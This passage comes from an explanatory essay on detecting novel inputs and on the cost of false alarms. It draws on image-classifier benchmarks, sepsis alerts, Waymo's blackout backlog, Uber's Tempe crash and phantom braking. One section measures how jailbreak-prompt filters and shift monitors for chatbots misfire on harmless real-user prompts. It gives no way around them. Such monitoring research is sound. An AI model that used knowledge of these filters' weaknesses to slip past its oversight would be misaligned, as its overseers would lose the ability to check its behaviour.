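DINOv2 dates from 2023, so newer networks may well do better. But part of the gain from pre-training comes from overlap between the pre-training data and the test images. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found a jump in detection among those pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, with hardly any change in their accuracy on known images. ImageNet-OOD consists of pictures from ImageNet-21K, so those networks had already seen the kinds of thing that were counted as novel in the test. Broader pre-training does help in use, because the network will meet fewer new things, but the score is then a poor guide to how the detector would handle something that was also absent from the pre-training data.

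More recent evidence comes from Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, who ran eight methods on the OpenOOD test sets. They report FPR@95, the figure with two opposite definitions; under the one that Zhang and colleagues use, it is a false-alarm rate. A useless detector scores 95% under either. With ImageNet as the known data, four of the methods gave these percentages:

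| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 50 | 93 | 88 |
| ASH-S | 35 | 99.7 | 99 |
| SCALE | 34 | 77 | 90 |
| RAS (their own) | 41 | 45 | 55 |

SCALE gave the best result of all on ResNet-50 but was close to useless on ViT-B/16. This is because SCALE, like ASH-S, rescales the values in the network's last internal layer by a ratio of sums, a calculation that assumes none of those values is negative. ResNet-50 sets negative values to zero, while the other two networks keep them. Only two of the ten high-scoring ImageNet classifiers that Guglielmo and Masana list set them to zero, so a developer who upgraded to a better classifier could easily break the detector.

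These results do not form a single trend, because the known data, the novel data and sometimes the type of error differ between them. The best combinations have clearly improved on hard tests since 2020, but the spread between combinations has hardly narrowed. Guglielmo and Masana's full results range from 34% to 99.8%. The spread matters more for a safety argument than the best figure, because developers cannot choose which novel inputs arrive.

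### Are detectors measuring the wrong thing?

Li and colleagues think that better scoring rules won't solve the problem, because training a classifier doesn't require it to learn the features a detector needs. A network that separates cars from trucks needs only features that differ between cars and trucks. If a dog shares some of the truck features, the network will classify it as a truck with high confidence. Li and colleagues trained a small network on this task, and its confidence on pictures of dogs was nearly identical to that on pictures of trucks.

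In their view, a score based on class probabilities measures uncertainty about which known class fits. A network can therefore be unsure about a known input or confident about a novel one. For the first case, they used ImageNet photographs that contain several known objects, so more than one label is correct. The networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other known images, and the scores barely separated them from ImageNet-OOD pictures, with an AUC of about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. For the second case, they used photographs of striped surfaces, a kind absent from ImageNet. The networks were as confident about the stripes as about known images, and every probability-based score performed at about chance.

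Distance-based scores have a related weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs almost completely overlapped with the cats in the network's internal representation, because the task had never required the network to separate them. The Mahalanobis detector got an AUC of 0.537. No other rule applied to the same features could have done much better, since the features lacked the information needed to tell dogs from cats.

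To estimate how much of the error is of this kind, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier fitted to examples of both known and novel features. Even with the largest DINOv2, it fell more than 5 percentage points short of a perfect AUC on ImageNet-OOD. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a non-linear classifier might find a separation that a linear one misses. But a real detector would not have the examples of novel images that the oracle learned from.

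Much of the remaining error comes from features that are present but irrelevant. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to choose how many directions of the internal representation to keep, the Mahalanobis AUC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the choice did not carry over from one set of novel images to another. With one network, the directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse on textures and on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

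They then went through the usual remedies:

- **Combining probability and distance scores** helped on textures but not consistently elsewhere.
- **Outlier exposure**, which trains the network to be unsure about sample novel images, improved detection on most collections but not on handwritten digits. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on known kinds whose appearance had changed, so the classifier got worse under background shift.
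- **An extra "anything else" class** worked when the novel inputs resembled the samples. With keyboards and porcupines as the known classes, and cups and skyscrapers as the samples of everything else, the network caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice.
- **Measuring the network's uncertainty about its own parameters** became less useful as the known data grew. With enough known data that uncertainty vanishes, although novel inputs still exist.

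Modelling the probability density of the known inputs is not a more principled solution, as Li and colleagues show with a one-dimensional example. Suppose known inputs follow N(0,1), novel ones follow N(2,1), and the detector flags inputs with low density under a model N(μ,1), with the threshold set to accept 95% of known inputs. With the accurate model, μ = 0, the detector accepts everything between −1.96 and 1.96 and misses 48% of the novel inputs. As μ moves towards minus infinity, the model describes the known inputs very badly, but the detector now accepts everything below 1.645 and misses only 36%. If the novel inputs instead follow N(−2,1), this second detector misses 99.99% of them, while the accurate model's detector still misses 48%.

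The quantity that would settle the matter is a ratio,

$$\frac{p(x \mid \text{novel})}{p(x \mid \text{known})},$$

and known data can supply only the denominator. This is where the critique meets the impossibility results. Li and colleagues want detectors that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution, but nobody can estimate that without some assumption about the other distribution. They acknowledge the difficulty in the case of the "anything else" class, which needs samples representative of what will arrive. For driving they consider that unrealistic, because each novel input is different.

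The critique is right that the usual scores measure something other than novelty, but they can still carry information about it. The largest DINOv2 missed about half of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, where chance would have missed 95%, so its scores clearly do. How closely doubt correlates with novelty depends on which novel inputs turn up. The correlation can be strong for one collection and absent for another, as it was for stripes, and we can't tell from the known data which to expect.

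### Missing familiar features

Dietterich gives a more specific account of what the scores measure. He explains the winged elephant by proposing that detectors respond to missing familiar features and not to new ones, which he and Guyer call the familiarity hypothesis.

The same mechanism would produce both kinds of error. A novel object that happens to have the right familiar features goes undetected, as the dogs did among the cats. A known object that is half hidden or badly lit shows fewer of its familiar features, so the detector flags it as novel. If this is right, background shift should cause false alarms even when every object in view is known. It would also explain why broad pre-training helps, since a network with more features has more ways to detect that something is missing.

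Two findings suggest that the hypothesis is incomplete. First, the photographs with several known objects scored as unfamiliar even though they contain plenty of familiar features. (Perhaps each object was smaller or partly covered, but Li and colleagues did not test this.) Second, if novel inputs only lacked familiar features, their internal activations should mostly be weaker. The theory behind SCALE relies on a similar assumption, that activations are higher, relative to their spread, for known images than for novel ones. Guglielmo and Masana found that this held in only one of the four main OpenOOD set-ups. Another method, ReAct, is based on the observation that novel images often make some activations abnormally *high*. Capping these activations lowered the energy score's error on ResNet-50 from 50% to 42%. Novel inputs therefore seem to excite some parts of a network as well as failing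 to excite others, and both effects give a detector useful information.

### Harmless prompts from real people

The clearest measurements of false alarms under background shift come from language models. Many chatbots have a filter that checks each prompt for attempts to make the model break its safety rules. Developers set the filter's threshold using prompts they know are harmless. These often come from tidy collections written for training or research, which differ from the way people write to a chatbot.

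Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested how well such thresholds transfer. They set the threshold of five detectors on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, so that 5% would raise an alarm. They then applied the same thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real users. They repeated this with four chat models, because four of the detectors read signals from inside the model. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable the text is. The false-alarm rates on ToxicChat, in percent, were:

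| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6 | 11.6 | 27.2 | 25.2 |
| Linear probe | 19.8 | 12.4 | 16.6 | 16.4 |
| GradSafe | 7.8 | 11.0 | 30.4 | 26.0 |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8 | 6.8 | 2.6 | 9.8 |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2 | 12.2 | 13.8 | 17.4 |

A threshold estimated from only 200 prompts will be somewhat off by chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance could plausibly push a 5% rate to about 9%, and 16 of the 20 figures are above that. On WildChat, a second collection of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5%. (The table is not a ranking of products, since Tehabsim and colleagues had to adapt some of the detectors to models they were not built for.)

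The calibration data caused the false alarms. For MTK and the linear probe, Dolly prompts score as more harmless than real users' prompts do, partly because both detectors also use Dolly prompts as their reference examples of harmless text. A threshold set on Dolly is therefore too low for real users' prompts. A few mislabelled prompts don't explain the false alarms, because removing WildChat prompts with obvious signs of an attempted attack changed little. The small calibration sample doesn't explain them either, because MTK thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat produced fewer false alarms.

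In the worst case in the table, the prompts GradSafe flags were about six times as common among real users as among curated prompts, so the limit *B* from the previous section would have to be at least about 6. A developer who had assumed *B* = 3 before launch would have promised a false positive rate of at most 15% and got 30%.

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts largely solved this problem. MTK's false-alarm rate on a separate part of ToxicChat was between 3.2% and 5.4%, although a stricter threshold for raising an alarm also lets more harmful prompts through. Thresholds set on ToxicChat or WildChat worked better on the other dataset than thresholds set on Dolly did, but neither transferred exactly. This fix also requires real traffic, or something close to it, which a developer may not have before launch.

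Some operators add a monitor that watches for distribution shift itself, and these monitors have false alarms of their own. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, studied one that looks at a safety filter's most recent scores, typically the last 100 or 200, and compares them with a fixed reference set. It computes

$$D = \max_x \left| F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|,$$

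where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*, and it raises an alarm when *D* exceeds a threshold. The alarm concerns the whole recent stream, so a false one is an announcement that the traffic has changed when the users are still sending harmless prompts.

Leong calibrated the monitor on harmless prompts from one source, then tested it on a mixture of harmless prompts from five: a safety dataset, general conversation, code, creative writing and multi-turn chats. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, a factor of 5.4. The monitor correctly detected that the mixture had a different distribution of scores, but it cannot distinguish a harmless difference from a dangerous one. Recalibrating on a representative sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6%.

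This exploratory test covered one filter and 3,768 prompts, and the mixture was probably tamer than real traffic. Leong first removed every prompt that the filter scored as more likely unsafe than safe, which took out 62% of the creative writing. Code was meant to make up 15% of the stream but ended up at about 2%. A second kind of monitor, which adds up small deviations over time, gave contradictory results. Its false-alarm rate rose to nearly 100% in one run but only from 6.1% to 6.6% in another run of nominally the same experiment, and Leong does not say which is right.

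## What happens when a deployed system raises too many alarms, or suppresses them?

In the experiments described so far, a false alarm only lowered a detector's score. In a deployed system, someone or something has to respond to it. A nurse goes to a bedside, a reviewer looks through a car's cameras, or the car brakes. If alarms come too often, people ignore them, switch them off, or redesign the system to suppress them, and any of these can cause a real danger to be missed.

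### Sepsis alerts in the first wave of COVID-19

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and treatment works best early. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports a 4% increase in mortality for each hour of delay. Many hospitals therefore run software that scores each patient's risk from the medical record and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model looks for one known danger, unlike a novelty detector, but it also compares a score with a threshold, so a change in the patients can raise its false-alarm rate in the same way.

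COVID-19 changed the hospital patient population within weeks. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected the sepsis model's scores from four health systems and aligned them by the week of the first COVID-19 case. They counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
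|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The number of patients fell by 35% and the number of daily alerts rose by 43% between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it. Nurses at the University of Michigan reported getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission.

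Wong and colleagues did not check which of the patients had sepsis, so these figures count all alerts, not just false alarms. They point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. That explains only part of the rise in the table. Even if the hospitals had lost only patients who would never have caused an alert, the original 953 daily alerts would have been spread over 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%, so the hospitals must also have had patients who scored higher than the people previously in those beds.

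More than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so some of the extra alerts were probably correct. Suppose, for illustration, that one alert in ten was correct before the increase, which means 95 correct alerts a day and 858 false ones. If all the extra alerts were correct, the number of false alarms would have stayed the same and correct alerts would have risen from 95 to 505 a day. The alert counts can't rule out this fivefold rise in three weeks. It seems large, but those weeks were unusual.

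Whether an alert was correct made less difference to the nurses, because a correct alert takes at least as long to answer as a false one. Hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infection, so even a correct alert about a COVID-19 patient might have prompted the wrong steps.

The pause also removed the warnings for patients with ordinary bacterial sepsis. How much the hospital lost depends on how good the warnings were. Several validations, including one published in 2021 on Michigan's own patients, found the model poor at separating patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that such studies gave AUCs between 0.47 and 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

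### The revised sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which uses a different kind of model and which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were running it, while more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For each health system, they set a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases and examined the false alarms it produced.

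| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Patients without sepsis who set off an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to handle for each case that begins within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version predicted sepsis better than the old one at every site, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. But at least 74% of the patients it flagged still did not develop sepsis. Staff who learn that most alerts are wrong tend to respond more slowly or not at all, which clinicians call alarm fatigue or alert fatigue.

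The false-alarm rate was four times as high at Michigan as at MetroHealth, even though both hospitals had tuned the model to their own patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model performs better on sepsis that begins before admission than on sepsis that develops in hospital, in patients with more complicated illnesses. The threshold scores also ranged from 14 to 37, so one hospital can't use another's threshold. Similarly, a safety filter's threshold set on curated prompts failed on real ones.

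Hospitals can cut the number of alerts by silencing repeats, for example during the eight hours after each alert about a patient. In a simulation by Wong and colleagues, this substantially reduced the total, but the proportion of wrong alerts stayed high.

Discarding unreliable early scores can also miss sepsis cases, which the table leaves out. Epic recommends discarding the model's scores during the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, because they vary a great deal. Some patients already meet the criteria for sepsis by then. Wong and colleagues excluded these cases, which made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases at the four sites, with the highest share at Michigan. A threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan catches only about 42% of all cases there.

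Even these results may slightly overstate the model's performance, because the model was already alerting doctors during the study. An alert can prompt a doctor to order the cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

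### Driverless taxis in a blackout

A hospital can spread its alerts among many nurses, and most patients deteriorate at different times. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had a harder problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and traffic lights went dark across the city.

Waymo had already designed these cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car may request that a person confirm its choice before it proceeds. Waymo reported in a blog post three days later, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The blackout also caused a concentrated spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. Replies came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then suspended the service, directed the cars to pull over, and returned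 them to its depots in waves.

This was a background shift in which a rare known input became common. Waymo did not publish how many requests there were, how many people answered them, or how long the delays lasted, so nobody can calculate from its post how far the review system fell short. An invented example shows how such a system can go from keeping up easily to falling hopelessly behind in a few minutes.

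Suppose a company has 1,000 cars and 20 reviewers, and each review takes one minute. The reviewers can clear 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car asks for help once every two hours, which makes 500 requests an hour and leaves the reviewers idle more than half the time. In a blackout, each car meets dark traffic signals and asks for help 20 times an hour. That makes 20,000 requests an hour, so the backlog grows by 18,800 an hour. A request sent ten minutes into the blackout would wait more than two and a half hours.

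The calculation assumes that cars keep driving and sending requests while they wait. If a car stops until it gets a reply, it sends no further requests, and the queue can't grow beyond the size of the fleet. The city is no better off, because the reviewers still release only 1,200 cars an hour, and each released car drives for about three minutes before it has to stop again. The fleet settles at about 60 cars moving and 940 standing still. It takes about ten minutes for the first 900 to stop.

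The trouble comes from correlated requests. If cars request help independently, busy moments for some coincide with quiet moments for others. The hourly total in the example would typically vary by about 22 either side of 500, and an hour with 1,200 requests would practically never occur. But a blackout makes every car request help at once. A three-hour blackout once a year would raise the annual average only from 0.5 requests per car per hour to 0.507, so a manager who watched the average would barely notice it.

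Small outages would not give much warning either. The 20 reviewers could handle a blackout that affected up to 35 of the 1,000 cars, or a citywide blackout if the fleet had only 60 cars. Waymo's history seems to fit this pattern. The company said it introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution in its early days, that they worked during smaller outages, and that it was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

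The company in the example would need 334 reviewers to keep up, and nearly all of them would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. It could instead have the cars send fewer requests, as Waymo chose to do. Waymo announced that it would send its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and continue training first responders.

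Giving the cars information about the power cut is a sensible remedy because correlated alarms often share a cause. If 900 cars request confirmation that a dark signal means a power cut, one answer can serve them all. But if that answer is wrong for some intersections, many cars may make the same mistake. During the blackout, police officers directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where the four-way-stop rule doesn't apply, and a car that requests confirmation less often has to detect the officer itself.

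Critics objected more to what the cars did while they waited for help, which is a question of fallback design. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that the cars appeared to stop in intersections and lanes of moving traffic. An automated vehicle that can't continue should reach a "minimal risk condition", roughly a reasonably safe state, and Smith has argued for years that the industry standard should specify how safe that state must be. In his view, a car that pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not should arguably count as level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, not level 4. Roughly, a level 3 car may depend on a person to rescue it, and a level 4 car may not.

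Smith also suggested several explanations for the jams, which he labelled as speculation:

- The power cut might have knocked out the wireless links to the cars.
- The cars might have rejected whatever the remote staff proposed.
- The company might have lacked a good way to sort and assign requests once they exceeded its capacity.

Waymo's post, which he later added to his own, fits the last explanation best. Smith had noticed in pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. If so, the order of the replies matters, because answering a car at the back of a jam does nothing until the one in front has moved. A system that treats each car separately would not account for this.

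He also thought the emergency had been foreseeable. He and Matt Wansley had called for planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications, and a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency plans in late 2024. He wanted Waymo to explain in much more detail what had gone wrong, what it did not yet know, and when it had made the changes it promised.

### Delayed braking in Tempe

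Uber had gone much further in holding back responses to possible false alarms. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its test vehicles, a modified Volvo SUV that was driving itself with an operator behind the wheel, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed this timeline of the last seconds from the vehicle's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

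| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected her by radar and labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Relabelled her an unknown object and assumed that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle, which it soon expected to continue along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Labelled her unknown again, partly in the car's path, and planned to steer round her |
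| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle fully in the car's path, recognised an emergency and held back its response |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Handed over control as the operator turned the wheel, at 39 mph |

The delay at 1.2 seconds was a deliberate feature that Uber called action suppression. If the system detected an emergency that required hard braking, it held off for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform violent manoeuvres for no reason. The car did not alert the operator when the delay began.

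After the second was up, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It could slow the car at no more than 7 metres per second squared, about 70% of the acceleration due to gravity, and had to build up to that rate gradually. If braking within those limits could not prevent the collision, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, rather than braking hard to make the crash less severe.

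The one-second delay may not have made much difference on its own. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the system had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its limits, the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph, which is less severe but not safe. Much of the available time had passed before the delay began, because the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but failed to recognize that she was crossing.

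That failure is closely related to the problem of novel inputs. Uber's software made no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian. It labelled her an unknown object more than once, but it assumed that unknown objects would stay where they were and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to see that she was moving across the road. A better novelty detector would not have helped much, because the system already labelled her unknown and did nothing useful with that label.

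Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. With that braking active, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

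Uber relied on the operator to deal with emergencies. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and begin to respond. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors.

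Her inattention was also a predictable result of the design. The NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing an automated system's failures when it fails rarely, and she had completed the same route 73 times with the system driving. She got no alert until 0.2 seconds before the impact. A person can be a poor safeguard after a long run of uneventful trips, as well as when there are too many alerts to deal with, as there were for the Michigan nurses.

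The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing an action may be technically reasonable, since an experimental system will raise false alarms. But it objected that Uber had combined this delay with a decision not to brake for an unavoidable crash, and had left too few other safeguards in place.

After the crash, Uber shortened the delay in stages and then removed it. It also let the car increase its braking four times as quickly and brake hard even if this would only soften an impact, and it kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms or unnecessary hard braking. This is only limited evidence that the original delay added risk for little benefit, because Uber was by then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph, and a car has less need to brake hard at low speed.

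### Braking for nothing

Uber's fear of unnecessary braking had some basis. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, its test vehicles were involved in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The NTSB did not say how many of these followed a sudden stop. US regulators have also investigated ordinary cars for what drivers call phantom braking, when a car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there.

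One of these cases concerned 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation in February 2022. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) describes complaints that cars on clear highways suddenly lost 10 to 20 mph. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely. The braking came from Tesla's driver-assistance features, including Autopilot and cruise control, not from automatic emergency braking.

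NHTSA closed the case on 29 June 2026. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), the agency cited a low demonstrated hazard and a large drop in reports after Tesla updated its software in early 2022. The agency had about 300 reports when it opened the case and received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA's closing summary, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists about 25,900 incidents in total, most reported by the manufacturer, and no crashes or injuries.

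Complaint counts are a loose measure of false alarms. Complaints about Tesla's braking rose when the company stopped using radar in 2021, which could reflect a real change in the error rate. They also rose after Tesla announced a recall for phantom braking, which may have made drivers more likely to report it. Complaints later fell, but the drop doesn't show whether the cars became more likely to miss real obstacles. A manufacturer can reduce unnecessary braking by improving the car's perception or by making the car brake less readily, and complaints would fall in both cases.

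A smaller case involving Honda had worse results. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* (2025) reports that in January 2025 NHTSA moved from a preliminary investigation to an engineering analysis, in which its staff examine the vehicles themselves. The analysis covered 295,125 cars. Investigators had reviewed 475 reports of unwarranted emergency braking. Three of these described a crash, and two of those three alleged injuries. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system's limits. Its dealers could not reproduce the problem and had told customers the braking was normal.

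Tesla's cars had more than 20 times as many recorded incidents per vehicle as Honda's, yet only the Honda reports included crashes. The two sets of reports come from different kinds of records, so the ratio means little by itself. But the difference in crashes makes sense if the harm from a false alarm depends mainly on how hard the car brakes. The driver behind has time to react when the car ahead slows by 10 or 20 mph, but may not if it makes an emergency stop.

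Gentle braking would make false alarms much less harmful, but it is much less effective when the obstacle is real, as the gradual slowdown in Tempe showed. A manufacturer therefore can't choose an acceptable alarm rate without knowing what the car will do after each alarm. That choice will soon affect more drivers because the United States is making automatic emergency braking compulsory. However, NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announced a move to give manufacturers more time to comply.

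## What error rate is tolerable in a safety-critical setting?

A detector that misses 5% of novel inputs may be good enough for sorting stream insects and far too poor for driving a car. The tolerable rate depends on how often dangerous novelties arrive and how much harm follows when the detector misses one. Safety engineers therefore start from a risk budget, which is the highest hazard rate they will accept. The hazard rate is the expected number of dangerous events per hour of operation, and for novel inputs it is

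$$\text{hazard rate} = \text{rate of novel inputs} \times \text{missed-novelty rate} \times \text{chance that a miss causes harm}.$$

Suppose a vehicle meets one dangerous novelty per 1,000 hours, 1% of misses cause harm, and the budget is 10<sup>−8</sup> harmful events per hour, or one in 100 million hours. The highest tolerable missed-novelty rate is then

$$\frac{10^{-8}}{10^{-3} \times 10^{-2}} = 10^{-3},$$

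so the detector may miss at most 0.1% of the dangerous novelties. With the same budget and other surroundings, the limit can be almost anything:

| Dangerous novelties | Misses that cause harm | Highest tolerable missed-novelty rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 10 hours | 10% | 0.0001% |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 0.1% | 100% |

The system in the last row doesn't need a detector at all.

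A developer who can't guarantee any limit on misses has to use a miss rate of 100% in the formula. For the vehicle in the second row, that gives a hazard rate of 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour, a thousand times the budget. The rest of the system must then reduce the hazard rate by a factor of 1,000. The developer could keep the vehicle to roads where dangerous novelties are rarer, make it drive slowly enough that a miss seldom hurts anyone, or do both and reduce the rate by a factor of about 32 with each. But these figures are estimates too, and the same event can worsen several of them. For example, a new disease raises the number of novel scans a hospital receives, and it may also produce scans that the detector is bad at recognising.

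Aviation regulators reason similarly about equipment that guards against outside events, such as a fire in the cargo hold. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on certifying large aircraft, ties the equipment's required reliability to both the probability of the event and the severity of the outcome.

### Averages that hide a bad hour

The formula works for a single set of conditions but can mislead when its inputs are averaged across different conditions. Suppose the vehicle spends 10% of its hours in rain. It meets 5.5 dangerous novelties per 1,000 hours in rain and 0.5 in dry weather, which averages one per 1,000 hours. Its detector misses 1% of them in rain and none in dry weather. Averaged over driving time, the missed-novelty rate is 0.1%, exactly the limit. But 55% of the novelties occur in rain, so the detector misses 0.55% of all novelties,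 and the hazard rate is 5.5 times the budget overall and 55 times the budget in rain.

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, make a related criticism of safety arguments that give a learned component one overall failure probability. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night with high wind, estimate a failure probability for each, and weight each estimate by how often its situation occurs. This shows which situations have little evidence, but it still assumes that the failure probability is roughly constant within each one.

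The FAA restricts averaging more directly. If a failure can occur only in certain phases of flight, the manufacturer must meet the target for those phases and may not average the risk over the whole flight. A similar rule would require the vehicle to meet the budget in the rain or not drive in it.

### A separate limit for false alarms

A detector that flags everything satisfies the formula, so false alarms need a separate limit. That limit depends on what the fallback does and how many interruptions people will tolerate.

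Suppose a car processes 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, and its operator can tolerate one false alarm per 100 hours. The false-alarm rate can then be at most one in 3.6 million images, or about 2.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> per image. The usual threshold, which flags 5% of known inputs, would produce 1,800 false alarms an hour.

This calculation treats every image as an independent chance of a false alarm, but successive images are nearly identical. If false alarms always came in runs of ten and the car responded once to each run, the rate per image could be ten times as high. The developer might also make the car wait for three alarms in a row before responding. If errors were independent, this would relax the limit to about 0.65% per image, because 0.0065 cubed is about 2.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. But a shadow that triggers one false alarm will probably trigger another a tenth of a second later,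 so the limit would rise by much less than that.

False alarms also use up the risk budget when the fallback is itself dangerous. If unnecessary hard braking hurts someone once in 10,000 times, one false alarm per 100 hours causes 10<sup>−6</sup> harmful events an hour, which is 100 times the budget in the example. To stay within the budget, the car could have at most one false alarm per 10,000 hours, and that rate would leave none of the budget for missed novelties.

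Even a detector that looks excellent may be unable to meet both limits. The one in the bell-curve example, with known scores around 4 and novel ones around 0, cannot. Reducing its false alarms to 2.8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> would require lowering the threshold to about −1, where it misses 84% of novel inputs. Reducing its misses to 0.1% would require raising the threshold to 3.09, where it flags 18% of known inputs, or about 6,500 images an hour. The average scores would have to be about 8.1 standard deviations apart to meet both limits.

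(This comparison is somewhat too harsh on the detector. A miss matters only if the car fails to notice the object in time, and the car usually gets many images of it. How much the extra images help depends again on how different they are from one another.)

### Most alarms about rare events are false

Suppose one input in 10,000 is novel, and the detector catches 95% of novel inputs and flags 5% of known ones. A million inputs then include 100 novel ones, of which the detector catches 95. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 known inputs. The share of alarms that are real is

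$$\frac{95}{95 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.2\%,$$

or about one in 527.

This is the base-rate effect. When an event is rare, even a small error rate on everything else produces far more alarms than the event does. A more sensitive detector barely helps, because even if it caught all 100 novel inputs, only 0.2% of alarms would still be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 0.01%.

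The detector in this example is still informative. Only about one in 190,000 of the inputs it accepts is novel, compared with one in 10,000 of all inputs, so an accepted input is about 19 times less likely to be novel. Whether that is worth 527 alarms for each real one depends on how disruptive the response is. Stopping a car in traffic is much more disruptive than saving a flagged image for an engineer to look at later.

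Distribution shift also changes the share of alarms that are real. If an outbreak makes one input in 100 novel and the two error rates stay the same, about 16% of alarms are real. If background shift instead raises the false-alarm rate to 25%, the share falls to 0.04%. Staff who have learned from experience how seriously to take an alarm may therefore trust alarms too much or too little soon after conditions change.

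### Missed cases against unnecessary work-ups

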